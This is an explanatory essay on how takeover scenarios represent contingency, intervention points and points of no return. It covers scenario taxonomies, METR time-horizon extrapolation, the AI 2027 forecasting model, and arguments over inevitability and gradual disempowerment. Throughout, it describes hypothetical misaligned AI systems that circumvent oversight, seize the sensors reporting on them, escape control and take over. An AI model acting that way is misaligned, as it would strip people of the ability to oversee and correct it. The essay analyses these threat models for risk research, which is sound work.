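# How scenario analysis represents contingency and intervention points in pathways to AI takeover

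## What takeover scenarios are and what contingency means

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence systems hold decisive control over human affairs and people cannot regain it. It may happen suddenly or over many years, and people may or may not survive it. Because no takeover has happened, researchers and governments study the possibility largely through scenarios. A scenario is a structured description of one possible future and the steps that lead to it, with or without a probability. Readers can ask whether each step had to happen and whether stopping it would have changed the outcome.

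A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at practically every intellectual task.

Many authors use the broader term "loss of control" instead of "takeover". *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, notes that the term technically covers a chatbot slipping past one of its own safeguards. It also describes a scale from the safety organisation Apollo Research, which runs from harmful "deviations", through severe damage that people can still contain with difficulty, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. Only strict loss of control is takeover in the sense used here, and it need not be violent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between AI systems that actively exercise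 power over people, systems that undermine people's ability to get what they want, and systems that simply come to play the key role in deciding humanity's future.

### Forms of takeover

The oldest and best-known takeover scenario is a sudden seizure of control, in which a single system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and overpowers everyone before they can respond. In another scenario, many systems take over together, with none dominant, by running so much of the economy or the armed forces that people can no longer overrule them. In a third, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, people hand over one decision after another to AI until what they want no longer affects much.

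*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven published scenarios and finds that three variables are enough to tell them apart: whether AI capability jumps suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and which misaligned goals the systems have. The paper distinguishes goals that come from outer misalignment from those that come from inner misalignment. In outer misalignment, developers train a system on a poor objective, such as reducing reported crime when they wanted less crime, and the system pursues that objective faithfully. In inner misalignment, training leaves the system with some other goal that nobody specified.

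| Scenario | Speed | Systems | What they pursue | How control becomes irrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | A badly chosen objective, or a goal that arose by accident in training | The system rapidly becomes superintelligent |
| Flash economy | Fast | Many | Maximum production, each in its own industry | Within about two years people depend on the machine economy and cannot fight it |
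| What failure looks like, part 1 | Slow | Many | Proxies such as reported life satisfaction | No single moment |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Slow | Many | A world that looks good to human judges | The systems can seize the sensors that report on them |
| Production web | Slow | Many | Maximum output | The systems start using up resources people need, once nobody can stop them |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Slow | Many | Unplanned goals, with influence as a means | A war, disaster or cyberattack sets off cascading failures |
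| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One | Varies | One project's lead becomes decisive |

The seven scenarios do not cover every possibility. Clarke and Martin cite a survey in which AI safety and governance researchers thought that brain in a box and the two parts of "What failure looks like" covered about half of the existential catastrophes AI might cause.

The forms also overlap. Flash economy and production web, both by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, are nearly the same story at two speeds, so knowing that a scenario involves many systems doesn't tell us how long people have to react. One form can lead into another. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts a "decisive" loss of control, which is overt and quick, with an "accumulative" one, in which vulnerabilities build up until some event triggers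 the loss of control. The second part of "What failure looks like" describes years of slow build-up followed by a collapse. The speed of a scenario also doesn't determine whether AI systems or people are doing the acting. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the International AI Safety Report calls a loss of control active when systems circumvent or oppose oversight, and passive when people delegate important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure.

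These differences change what an author has to assume. A brain-in-a-box story depends almost entirely on a technical premise, the sudden leap, and competition between developers hardly matters. A slow story depends largely on claims about how people behave, because they see trouble coming and keep deploying the systems anyway. Clarke and Martin think that strong competitive pressure is probably needed to explain why.

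### Forecasts and kinds of scenario

A forecast gives the likelihood of an event or its likely timing, such as "a 10% chance of takeover by 2040", without telling a story. Scenario planning began as a different exercise. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US military, wrote accounts of the future as if people living in it had written them, and adopted the word "scenarios" for them, according to the encyclopedia entry *Scenario planning*. In 1961 Kahn founded the Hudson Institute and extended the method to public policy, while in France Gaston Berger was developing a parallel method built around futures worth aiming for. Pierre Wack brought scenarios into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where in the early 1970s his team had managers think through a sharp rise in the oil price before the shock of 1973. Wack tried to separate what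 was already bound to happen from what was still open, which is still the hard part of scenario planning.

The term "scenario" is now used more loosely than Kahn used it. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. It counts predictive work as scenario work, though it notes that Kahn would have objected.

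An exploratory scenario describes what could happen. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five, ranging from a slowdown in AI progress to a "take-off" with dangerous misaligned systems. The office gives no likelihoods, and it deliberately leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government so that officials can test policies against each future. The take-off scenario is therefore not evidence that the British government would do nothing.

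A predictive scenario is its authors' best guess at what will happen. The best-known example in this field is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues. Its stated aim is predictive accuracy, but its authors also call it one of many possible futures. These descriptions are compatible because even the most likely of thousands of paths can be very unlikely to come true in every detail. The authors later had to explain that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

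A prescriptive scenario describes what should be done. *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, is described in the text as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. However, it also includes a prediction that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Scenarios often combine recommendations and predictions in this way, so a critic has to distinguish them and judge each by the appropriate standard.

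### Two senses of contingency

An outcome is contingent when it depends on earlier events or choices that could have gone differently. This definition combines two ideas that the philosopher of biology John Beatty distinguished in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), while examining Stephen Jay Gould's claim that the history of life would turn out differently if it could run again.

In one sense, an outcome is contingent *upon* what happened earlier. Whales have no legs, but they still have the remains of a pelvis because their ancestors walked on four legs. With different ancestors, they would have had a different anatomy. Beatty contrasts this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl. It could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, so we can't infer from its position where it started.

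In the other sense, an event is contingent in itself if things might have gone differently from the same starting point. Gould suspected that survival among the strange animals of the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, was something like a lottery between equally fit forms. Beatty combines the two senses for history, where the earlier stages of a contingent sequence were necessary for the outcome but not sufficient.

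*Historicity and Explanation* (Ereshefsky and Turner, 2019) presents this as a branching tree, with probabilities that follow the work of Eric Desjardins. History starts at A and may go to B1 or B2. From B1 it may go to C1 or C2. If the steps from A to B1 and from B1 to C1 each have a probability of 0.5, then C1 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If something cuts the probability of B1 to 0.2, the probability of C1 falls to 0.1.

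Now suppose that C1 is a takeover and that B2 also leads to takeover half the time. The total chance of takeover is then 0.5 however likely B1 is. With B1 at 0.5 the sum is 0.25 + 0.25, and with B1 at 0.2 it is 0.1 + 0.4. The route is still contingent, since history might go through B1 or B2, but the outcome is robust to which one occurs, so preventing B1 would not change the chance of takeover. A robust outcome is not necessarily a likely one, since the chance here is only one half. Conversely, an outcome could have a 95% chance and still depend entirely on a single event that somebody could stop.

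Real histories show the same pattern. Beatty reports that no species of *Anolis* lizard lives on more than one of four Caribbean islands, yet each island has the same four types, including a short-legged one for twigs and a longer-legged one for tree trunks and the ground. Ereshefsky and Turner cite Kim Sterelny's work on human history, where some outcomes do not depend on particular individuals' decisions because whole populations and their institutions push toward the same result. People who think AI takeover is robust in this way usually point to competition. They argue that if one company holds back, another goes ahead, so it matters little which company or which year a scenario names. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the competition lasting.

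In *Historical contingency*, Yemima Ben-Menahem (1997) treats an outcome as more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. This distinguishes contingency from chance and lets people argue about contingency without first settling whether there is free will. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, applies this idea to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. A strict determinist can consistently believe that the First World War might have been avoided had the archduke survived in 1914, since nothing in a historian's description of the situation rules out his survival. Another determinist can believe that the war would have happened anyway. They disagree about whether nearby histories diverge or converge. For Bouterse, an inevitabilist thinks that there were few real alternatives or that nearly all of them led to much the same outcome.

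### Four claims about takeover

Arguments about AI risk often slide between four claims that need quite different support.

The weakest claim a scenario can support is that takeover is possible, and one coherent path is enough to show it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) offers stories in which AI leads to the deaths of all or nearly all people. The stories are possibilities, "not presented as inevitable", and are meant to answer people who ask how such a thing could happen at all. More stories of this kind would not show that takeover is likely. Showing that requires weighing the paths that end in takeover against the ones that do not, and a vivid narrative does not help with that.

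A stronger claim is that takeover is certain if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods and today's understanding of how AI systems work. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has this conditional form. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both of them work, comes close to this claim when it calls the "race" ending of the AI 2027 scenario the only realistic path that scenario presents. A conditional claim of this kind leaves open two ways to avoid takeover, because people might not build superintelligence, or might change the methods and understanding first.

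The last claim, that takeover will happen whatever people can realistically do, is the only inevitability claim. It follows from the conditional only if somebody will build superintelligence no matter what and the conditions will still hold when they do. Both premises are about politics and research, and evidence about the behaviour of AI systems does not settle them. People can also accept one and reject the other. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040* argues that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready, which would leave takeover avoidable.

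### Branch points and points of no return

A branch point is a moment from which two or more different continuations are possible. For a driver low on fuel on a motorway, one branch point is whether the next filling station is open, which nobody in the car can control. An intervention point is a place in the chain of causes where an available action would change the chance of a later step. For example, a passenger can mention the fuel gauge, or the driver can slow down to save fuel. Slowing down improves the odds but leaves the car on the same road. Taking the exit to an open station is an off-ramp, a branch by which identifiable people can leave the path altogether. The point of no return comes when the next exit is further away than the car can get even at its most economical speed. Nothing on the road marks this point, and the engine may run smoothly for another half an hour after it.

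Which of these a moment counts as depends on who is acting. The passenger cannot steer, and neither person in the car can build a filling station, though the road authority could have. The research group Convergence Analysis argues that, in AI strategy, a feature of the world that is rigid for one actor may be a lever for another. A claim that nothing can be done is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who cannot act.

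Takeover scenarios differ a good deal in where they put the point of no return. Clarke and Martin found none in the first part of "What failure looks like", where AI systems' goals gradually gain influence relative to human ones, so people living through it could not say when they lost control. Among the slow scenarios of outer misalignment, they argue that a worse objective brings an earlier point of no return, because less capable systems can take control without their own measures registering anything wrong. A worse objective also makes small accidents along the way more frequent or more severe, which gives people more warning even though they have less time.

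## Do claims of inevitability rest on extrapolation?

To claim that takeover is inevitable is to claim that the point of no return has already passed. Few writers say this outright, but many accept parts of an argument that leads there. In full, it runs:

1. AI capabilities will keep rising until AI systems surpass people at everything that decides who holds power.
2. Competition between companies and between states prevents anyone from stopping this.
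3. The resulting systems will be misaligned.
4. Superior systems win any conflict with people.

Therefore AI systems will take over, whatever people do.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are certain and misaligned systems would come into conflict with people. However, the premises need different kinds of evidence, and each is easier to defend as likely than as certain.

The claim that capabilities will keep rising extrapolates from a trend. AI systems have improved for over a decade and will probably improve next year too. But they are certain to keep improving until they surpass people only if nothing the growth depends on, such as money, chips, electricity or new ideas, can run short first. The claim that competition makes stopping impossible rests on a theory of incentives. Companies and states do have strong reasons to continue, but those reasons make stopping impossible only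 if they outweigh everything else for every leading developer and government, for as long as the work takes.

The claim about misalignment is technical. It is certain only if training goes wrong in every system powerful enough to matter and nobody finds a better method first. The claim about conflict is partly technical and partly strategic. A far stronger chess player almost always beats a weaker one, but both start with equal pieces. In a conflict with AI, people would start with control of the power stations, chip factories and armies, and the first system to surpass people might do so by a small margin.

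Suppose someone gives each of the four premises a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That would be a terrible risk, but it leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one premise is false. Takeover might also come about by other routes, which would raise the total risk. If each premise has a 99% chance instead, the chance that all four hold is about 96%, but even then takeover is not inevitable if a treaty could lower that chance.

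### Projecting the task-length curve

The best-known trend in AI capabilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR gives the same software tasks to human experts and AI agents. For each agent, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time the experts needed, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this "time horizon" measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can work alone.

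The UK Government Office for Science, in its June 2026 scenario report, cites METR's figure of a 12-hour horizon for February 2026. Reaching a working month of about 167 hours would take log₂(167 ÷ 12), or about 3.8, doublings. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for models since 2023, while the longer trend from 2019 to early 2025 was about seven months. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month after about 15 months, in May 2027. At seven months, it would take about 27 months, until May 2028.

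The starting point is also uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate. Cotra says the interval is so wide because the best models had nearly exhausted the benchmark. The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

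| Horizon in February 2026 | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 4 months | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 15 | 27 |
| 7.8 hours (alternative curve, 35% lower) | 18 | 31 |
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 20 | 35 |
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 5 | 9 |

In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the new figure falls between two extrapolations from the 12 hours measured in February. Over those nine months, a four-month doubling time would give about 57 hours, and a seven-month doubling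 time about 29. If the horizon keeps doubling at the new rate, it will reach a working month around the middle of 2027. The comparison is rough because METR changed the set of tasks and most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

Extrapolation has therefore done fairly well here, and forecasters who expected less have had to revise their forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

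Even if the projection comes true and an AI agent in mid-2027 completes half of the software tasks that take a person a month, we could not conclude anything about takeover from that alone. We would still need to know what the agent is trying to do, which computers it can reach, whether anyone checks its work, and what its operators do when a check fails. The Government Office for Science cites the 12-hour figure, yet AI progress slows in two of its scenarios. To reach severe danger, its take-off scenario adds misaligned systems and a race in which developers neglect safety. These are the premises about alignment and competition, and no task-length data support them. Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing from METR's graph about whether existential scenarios might occur, largely because the tasks are so unrealistic. But even if the tasks were perfectly realistic, we still could not infer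 takeover from task length alone.

The capability is also narrower than "a month of work" suggests. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on tasks from the company's own researchers, agents completed 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

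A model's horizon also depends on the success rate required. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its horizon at about four hours at 80% success, and Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that there were no figures for 95% or 99%. An AI system trying to seize power might get only one attempt before people reacted, so a 50% success rate would not be much use to it.

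Naam also compares benchmark forecasts with companies' internal data. He estimates the length of real research tasks that AI systems can complete with 80% success at about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that the curve in the original *AI 2027* was more than 100 times too high. A constant hundredfold gap would delay a given capability by a little over two years, because it equals fewer than seven doublings at four months each. However, Naam finds that the gap is growing, and the delay will grow with it if that continues.

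Some of the difference comes from work that needs judgment, such as choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models are improving at this kind of work too, but there are too few such tasks to fit a trend. Faisal says METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

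### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

Steady doubling would not produce the events of *AI 2027* on the scenario's schedule. A timelines model published alongside the story estimates when a "superhuman coder" will exist, meaning an AI that does the coding work of an AI company's researchers thirty times faster and thirty times more cheaply. One of the model's two methods extends METR's trend at 80% success, beginning with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025. Of the main forecasters, Eli Lifland would expect a superhuman coder once the horizon reaches ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic once it reaches a month and a half.

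They gave a weight of about 40% to an exponential curve and about the same to a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α.

The time t never exceeds T₀ ÷ α, however many doublings n there are. With the model's central values of 4.5 months for T₀ and 0.1 for α, that limit is 45 months. The curve includes infinitely many doublings within that time, so the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months.

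The choice of curve therefore matters more than the choice of threshold. On the exponential curve, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold after about 45 months and Lifland's after about 73. On the superexponential curve it takes about 29 and 37 months. Lifland's threshold is 80 times higher than Jurkovic's, and it costs only eight more months. (These figures leave out a further adjustment in the model, for AI speeding up AI research along the way, which brings the dates closer.)

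In 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal went through the model's code and published a long critique. The main objection was that the date of infinity depends only on T₀ and α. A starting horizon of a nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years would still produce a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. When another reader changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035. titotal also objected that the model fixed α at 10% with little explanation and no range of uncertainty, although α was one of its most influential numbers.

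titotal found the arguments for the curve weak as well. The authors had pointed out that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. But if an old model reached the public seven months after training and a new one after one month, then release dates make progress look faster than it was. The authors had also cited a recent speed-up in METR's data, which fits a move to a faster exponential just as well.

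Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it. He agreed to remove the argument about release dates and to correct parts of the write-up, and his revised model gave α a range of values. He did not accept titotal's broader objections to the method. The best argument on his side is that an AI able to do anything a person can do, however long it takes, would have an infinite time horizon by definition. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth in the time horizon must become faster than exponential at some point.

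This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend eventually, but it doesn't show when or how sharply. METR compared curves for models from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in finite time. METR has also seen no sign of a slowdown, but it adds that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. More recent evidence suggests some feedback. Naam cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal measure of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, with AI-assisted research the likely main cause by October 2026. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

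The dispute is therefore still open, and the authors have since revised their dates. But even a steep curve would not be enough to show that takeover is inevitable. People would have less time to respond, but they might still be able to.

### Competition and technological determinism

Capabilities rise because companies and governments pay for chips, electricity and research, and in principle they could stop paying. People who think these funders won't be able to stop usually appeal to some kind of technological determinism. Middlebury's *Technological Determinism* divides the idea into two parts: technology develops along a predictable path beyond cultural or political influence, and it then organises society in ways that further its own development. Only a strong version, in which technology leaves people no real choice in either respect, would support a claim of inevitability. In a weak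 version, technology makes some choices easier or more rewarding than others, but societies can still make the other choices.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe observed in 2015 that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of criticism, and he tried to recover what was sound in it. He classifies the claims called determinist by how much autonomy and how much influence on society they attribute to technology. He also argues that determinists and their opponents can both be right at different scales. A historian studying one laboratory will find many accidents and personal rivalries, while someone comparing whole civilisations over centuries may find that those civilisations ended up with much the same weapons and factories.

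Dafoe proposes a mechanism for the large-scale pattern, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. If some societies adopt a technology that makes them richer or stronger in war, and others refuse it for moral or religious reasons, the adopters conquer the others, outgrow them, or frighten them into copying. After enough rounds, nearly every surviving society has the technology, even if most people in most societies never wanted it. The mechanism does not require anyone to believe in progress. Japan's rulers let gunmaking dwindle during two centuries of near isolation, but the country rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

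The Japanese case also shows how the mechanism can fail. Without an immediate threat from rivals, a society could neglect a powerful weapon for generations. States that agree on limits and can check each other's compliance might do something similar deliberately. Selection also gives little basis for predicting timing. A ten-year delay matters little when comparing civilisations, but it could be decisive for people trying to learn how to control AI.

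The mechanism is also harder to apply to takeover, because competition favours technologies that benefit whoever adopts them, and an AI that escapes its owner's control does not benefit its owner. If the danger were obvious and immediate, competition would work against such systems. The argument holds only if the danger is delayed, hidden or disputed, so that developers gain from each step until it is too late. That may well be the case, but then the outcome depends on what people know and when they learn it, and both can change.

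A simple calculation shows how much a developer's decision to build superintelligence depends on its beliefs about rivals. Suppose the developer values winning the race safely at 1, a rival's safe victory at 0.2, nobody building superintelligence at 0.8, and a takeover at 0. Suppose also that the chance of takeover is p whoever builds superintelligence, so building is worth 1 − p.

- If the rival is sure to hold back, holding back is worth 0.8, and building pays only if p is below 20%.
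- If the rival is as likely as not to build, holding back is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × 0.8, and building pays if p is below about 56%.
- If the rival is sure to build, building pays at any p short of 100%.

A developer who thinks that superintelligence is coming anyway will therefore accept almost any risk to get there first, so believing in inevitability can help make it come true. But the calculation also means that two premises of the inevitability argument are in tension. If every developer were certain that the systems would be misaligned and would win, p would be 100% and nobody would have a reason to race. The competition premise is strongest when developers disagree about the danger or think it is moderate.

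### The historical case for and against

*The future of AI is already written* (2025), an essay from the company Mechanize, is a very clear statement of strong determinism. It holds that the course of civilisation "has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. It compares humanity to a stream running downhill into a valley, rather than to the usual captain steering a ship. Its historical evidence is convergence, since inventors have often created the same device independently at about the same time, and civilisations that had no contact with each other all developed farming, cities and writing. The essay concludes that AI agents able to replace human workers entirely are bound to arrive, because they will be worth much more than tools that only assist people. On this view, the only real choice is whether to hurry the change along or leave it to others.

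Convergence is evidence that people tend to discover useful things when the groundwork is in place. It is weaker evidence that they cannot hold back from using them, since a list of inventions that spread everywhere leaves out the ones that societies restricted or ignored. The form a technology takes may also be less settled than whether it arrives. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of household refrigerators, which run on electric motors rather than gas because of the electricity industry's influence over consumers decades ago. A determinist can rightly reply that people got refrigerators either way, but with AI the open question is mostly about form. Whether advanced AI is aligned, and who can switch it off, may be more like the choice of motor than the existence of refrigerators.

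Mechanize also does not predict takeover. In its essay, it welcomes full automation and expects people to be much better off. One can therefore believe that the technology is inevitable without believing that catastrophe is, and a takeover argument that relies on the essay's determinism needs separate premises about misalignment and conflict.

A more sceptical reading of history comes from Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that the best-known disputes about AI's future are mainly philosophical disagreements over how technology changes, and only secondarily disagreements about the technology itself. On one side are "transformationalists", who hold that continued AI development will inevitably have a profound effect on society. On the other are "skeptics", a more mixed group who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has strong and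 weak variants, which differ in how much risk of being wrong their members will tolerate. (These labels have nothing to do with strong and weak determinism.)

Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence without biology is possible, how far ahead one can sensibly predict technology, and what path development will follow. They conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument because they need favourable answers to all three. They also argue, in line with the calculation above, that belief in transformation creates pressure to move first.

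Showing that a claim carries a heavy burden of proof does not refute it, and advances in AI since the paper came out in August 2025 have made this burden considerably lighter. For example, a skeptic can no longer doubt that AI could do a week of skilled programming. The paper's criticism holds up better against "inevitably" than against "profound". The paper also deliberately sets aside whether AI's effect would help or harm, so even if the transformationalists were entirely right, the danger of takeover would still need a separate argument.

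### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim, though it can sound like the purest claim of inevitability. Because of the "if", the claim doesn't depend on the premises about rising capabilities and unstoppable competition. Nearly all of the book is about the other two premises.

On misalignment, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them piece by piece. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well on the training examples, and many different inner goals could produce that behaviour. They compare this with evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce, yet humans invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. On conflict, they argue that a far more intelligent opponent would find ways to win that people could not anticipate.

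Yudkowsky and Soares move from "likely" to "certain" mainly because they think people get only one try. Engineers usually learn from failure, but after a superintelligence has escaped control, nobody is left to apply the lesson. Critics can answer that developers will first learn from a long series of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method that works on systems too weak to take over may fail on the first one that can. Both sides are guessing about how well lessons carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones, and the evidence so far comes only from weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares make a serious case that the risk is high, but their certainty is harder to support because it requires the lessons to fail to carry over every time, for any technique in a very broad class.

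Yudkowsky and Soares do not base this argument on extrapolation from a curve. They do not claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, and they distinguish endpoints that are easy to predict from paths that are not. For example, an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can say where each molecule will go. They present their book's detailed story about an AI called Sable, which escapes and destroys humanity, as one of many possible illustrations. A slower trend would postpone the disaster they expect without weakening their argument for it.

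They also call for an international treaty that would ban the development of superintelligence, put large collections of AI chips under monitoring, and allow states to enforce the ban by force if necessary. They point out that the nuclear war many people expected after 1945 has not happened, partly because people worked to prevent it. These proposals would be pointless if takeover were strictly inevitable. In their account, people can still avoid takeover but are not doing so.

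### Determinism and pessimism about politics

One way to tell a determinist from a pessimist is to ask what would happen if the leading governments and companies decided tomorrow to stop. A pessimist thinks this would prevent the outcome but doubts that they will do it, while a determinist thinks that somebody else would carry on or that the same pressures would soon reverse the decision.

By this test, the Mechanize essay is deterministic about automation. *AI 2040*, as Axios describes it, is partly deterministic, since it treats the arrival of superintelligence as unavoidable but its date and consequences as open. Dafoe's theory is deterministic only where competition operates unchecked, and mostly over long periods. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain about a technical matter and deeply worried about a political one, but neither view makes them determinists.

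The line between pessimism and a claim of inevitability can blur in practice, because an inevitability claim concerns what people can *realistically* do. Someone who gives a treaty a 30% chance is a pessimist, but someone who gives it a one-in-a-million chance is in effect claiming inevitability, since they no longer count a treaty as an available action. Moving from the first estimate to the second takes a judgment about how governments, companies and voters behave when they are frightened. That judgment needs evidence about how people have responded to dangerous technologies before and how they are responding to this one. METR's measurements and theories of how training shapes an AI's goals can't support it.

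## How human reactions can redirect a path

Human reactions matter most in slow takeover scenarios, because people would have years to notice what was happening and try to stop it. Two detailed accounts of slow catastrophe explain why people might fail anyway. The philosopher Petr Jedlička replies that both accounts leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them.

### Gradual disempowerment

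*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need a productive population to raise tax revenue and willing police officers to crush a protest.

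Once AI can do most work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Workers earn a smaller share of income, so what they want to buy matters less. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, and Kulveit and colleagues compare them to states that rely on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens. In culture, destructive ideologies have tended to die out along with the communities they ruined, but an ideology spread by AI systems would not need healthy human followers. All of this can happen without any AI system plotting against people, even if each one does exactly what its operator asks.

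Several feedback loops speed the process up. Companies that profit from automation spend part of the money on lobbying and advertising, which bring friendlier laws and attitudes and increase their profits. Workers and employers who expect a job to disappear stop investing in the skills for it, which makes automation more necessary. Remedies can also feed a loop. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their standard of living but lose their economic leverage over the government and become financially dependent on it.

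People might end up comfortable but unable to decide anything important. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, and they suggest measures such as tracking AI's share of GDP, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue progressively. But they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because every limit sacrifices some value, which gives someone a reason to get around it. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

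### Accumulating harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a path on which many smaller harms weaken society's ability to recover, until another shock causes a collapse. In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Household devices are easy to hack, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots begin, and people who no longer trust any source of news can't organise a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

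The feedback loops here run between sectors. Automated trading systems react to one another and amplify market swings. An error in one AI system's output feeds into several others. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist it, and governments respond by increasing it again, which further weakens democratic institutions.

The story ends in a collapse, which is not strictly a takeover because no AI system has to end up in charge. But its early stages would also leave people less able to resist a takeover.

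### Jedlička's objection

Positive feedback amplifies a change, while negative feedback dampens it, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts contain only positive feedback.

In both, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, regards this as technological determinism with some social science added.

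The charge is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the path zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she mentions thresholds beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, and give reasons why each would lose force. But neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues trace a path on which resistance works, or consider how early it would have to start. Jedlička fills this gap with a set of social mechanisms, each of which could redirect a path.

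People react to what they believe AI is doing, which may differ from what it is actually doing. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. In the case of AI, Jedlička notes that the true cause of a company's lay-offs matters less than whom the public blames for them. A path can therefore change direction before any serious harm occurs, because people expect that harm, or continue after serious harm because people blame something other than AI.

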